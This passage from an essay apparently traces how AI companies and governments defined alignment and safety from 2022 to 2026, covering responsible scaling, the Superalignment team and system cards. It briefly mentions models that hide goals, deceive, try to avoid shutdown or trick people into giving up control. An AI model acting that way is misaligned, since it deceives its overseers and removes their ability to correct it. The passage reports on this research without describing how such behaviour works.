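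The phrase "responsible scaling" has an unusually clear history in these documents. Anthropic based its policy on the idea, which it credited to Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models. The British government lengthened the phrase to "Responsible Capability Scaling" while preparing for the Bletchley summit. Anthropic then gave its reply to the government the heading *Responsible Capability Scaling*, and Dragan and colleagues used the longer name too. The dates and distinctive wording suggest that researchers, companies and officials borrowed the phrase from one another, and there is no sign that a newspaper was involved.

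OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, between the publication of the first two frameworks, and he returned five days later. Much of the coverage presented the dispute as one about safety. OpenAI had planned its Preparedness Framework before the dismissal, although it published the framework a month afterwards. Its paper for the Bletchley summit, which ended two weeks before the dismissal, had already described the framework, the team behind it and the separate effort to align superintelligent systems "with human intent".

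The crisis may have affected OpenAI's rules about who makes decisions. SiliconANGLE's *New OpenAI safety team will have power to block high-risk developments* (2023) began with the board's power to overrule Altman, which was newsworthy that December because the board had recently dismissed him. OpenAI hasn't shown whether it wrote that rule before or after the dismissal. The company's description of the risks was stable. In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, given to a US Senate forum on 6 December, Mądry (2023) described its work on catastrophic risk in terms close to those of the summit paper.

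### Why companies used the control framing

The companies' definitions varied by intended audience at least as much as over time. The audiences in the table are inferred from each document's content and where it was published.

| Document | Main audience | Standard for alignment | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2022 | Customers | Users' intentions | Control |
| OpenAI, August 2022 | Researchers | Human values and intent | Control; some catastrophe and values |
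| OpenAI, February 2023 | Users and the public | Human values, with bounds set by society | Values; some control |
| Anthropic, March 2023 | General readers | "Our best interests"; human values | Catastrophe; some control and values |
| Microsoft, April 2023 | Users and the public | Company principles and user expectations | Control |
| Gabriel and McKee, April 2023 | Researchers and policymakers | Values chosen by a fair procedure | Values |
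| Shevlane, May 2023 | Developers and regulators | Behaving "as intended" | Control and catastrophe |
| OpenAI, July 2023 | Potential recruits | Human intent | Control and catastrophe |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Governments and the public | Human values; designers' or users' intent | Catastrophe; some control |
| OpenAI, autumn 2023 | Governments | Human intent | Control and catastrophe |
| Dragan and colleagues, May 2024 | Governments and the public | Human values and societal goals | Values; catastrophe in the framework itself |

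The simplest explanation for the control framing, that it describes what the technique does, fits OpenAI's 2022 models better than it fits Superalignment. OpenAI admitted that it had no method for controlling a superintelligent system, so "human intent" in that project was a goal the company had chosen. It could have chosen human values instead, as it had for the public in February.

Companies may also have described alignment as better service because that made it easier to sell. OpenAI reported that aligning a model can make it worse at other tasks, which it called an "alignment tax", and worried that nobody would adopt the methods if the tax was too high. Anthropic acknowledged that alignment methods were often "economically valuable" and that people disagreed about whether learning from human feedback was safety research. Anthropic thought it was, partly because later safety methods built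 on it. Both companies could have sincerely believed in this definition and also preferred it because it linked safety to sales.

There is less support for the suspicion that companies used control language to calm regulators, since OpenAI and Anthropic stressed catastrophe to officials and used their mildest language with customers. A critic could answer that a company also offers reassurance when it describes a terrible danger and then presents its own framework for managing it, and that this kind of reassurance favours voluntary rules. OpenAI did connect its framework to the voluntary commitments it had made to the White House. Published documents can't settle what motivated this, although internal drafts might.

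### Objections from staff

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. The company disbanded it in May 2024 after Sutskever, Leike and other safety researchers left, according to the explainer *What is superalignment?*. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that the team had at times struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the company's computing power.

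Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had "a lot more to do". In a longer statement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the company's record, promised rigorous testing and conceded that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching artificial general intelligence. They did not dispute Leike's account of how the team had been treated.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for protection for staff who raise concerns. They wrote that the companies knew much more about the risks than they were required to disclose, and had financial reasons to avoid oversight. Their list of risks ran from inequality and misinformation to human extinction, so they evidently worried about both present harms and catastrophe. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and welcomed debate.

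In March 2025, OpenAI published an account of its approach to safety and alignment in which it described its cautious, staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 as part of an older way of thinking. This account makes the earlier caution look excessive. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting history. He argued that the staged release was an early example of the gradual approach OpenAI now recommends.

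These critics objected to priorities, secrecy and an account of past events. None of them blamed the definition of alignment. Leike, who had helped write OpenAI's definition, still accepted the control framing when he resigned. He repeated that people urgently needed to learn how to "steer and control" systems smarter than themselves, but he no longer trusted the company to act on this.

### "Safety", "security" and system cards, 2025–2026

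Governments began to drop the word "safety" from official names in 2025. In February, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and ministers said it would concentrate on matters such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not bias or freedom of speech. In June, the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British institute still supported alignment research, and announced a £15 million fund for it in July.

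The choice between "safety" and "security" is not always deliberate. The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks* called the same three OpenAI groups "safety teams" in a caption and "security teams" in the text. The Decoder is a German publication, and German uses one word, *Sicherheit*, for both.

Companies mostly kept the older word, "safety". Google DeepMind updated its Frontier Safety Framework ten days before the British announcement, adding ways to deal with models that might trick people into giving up control, according to Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025). The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has chapters on "Industry-Wide Safety" and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap". Notes on the safety levels that organised the first version are now in an appendix.

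The companies changed their categories more than their titles. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* reduced its four main areas of risk to three and removed persuasion. It also separated safeguards against malicious users from safeguards against a misaligned model. For the second kind, it distinguished "value alignment", in which a model applies human values without being told to, from "instruction alignment", in which it understands and follows instructions. Gabriel had made a similar distinction in 2020, but most news glossaries had ignored it.

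Developers make related distinctions in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, has one chapter on safeguards, including whether the model refuses harmful requests, and another on alignment, including hidden goals, deception and attempts to avoid being shut down. Another chapter covers dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, reports jailbreaks and deception separately, and discusses biological safeguards under the company's Preparedness Framework. A journalist who read either card could have seen that guardrails and alignment are different, though many reports in 2023 had treated them as the same thing.

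These distinctions came from research. Shevlane had already separated misuse by a user from a failure of the model's alignment in May 2023, and Anthropic did the same that September. The distinctions omit cases like OpenAI's imagined chatbot designed to keep people on a platform. That chatbot could pass all three kinds of test because it needs no jailbreak, hidden goal or dangerous abilities.
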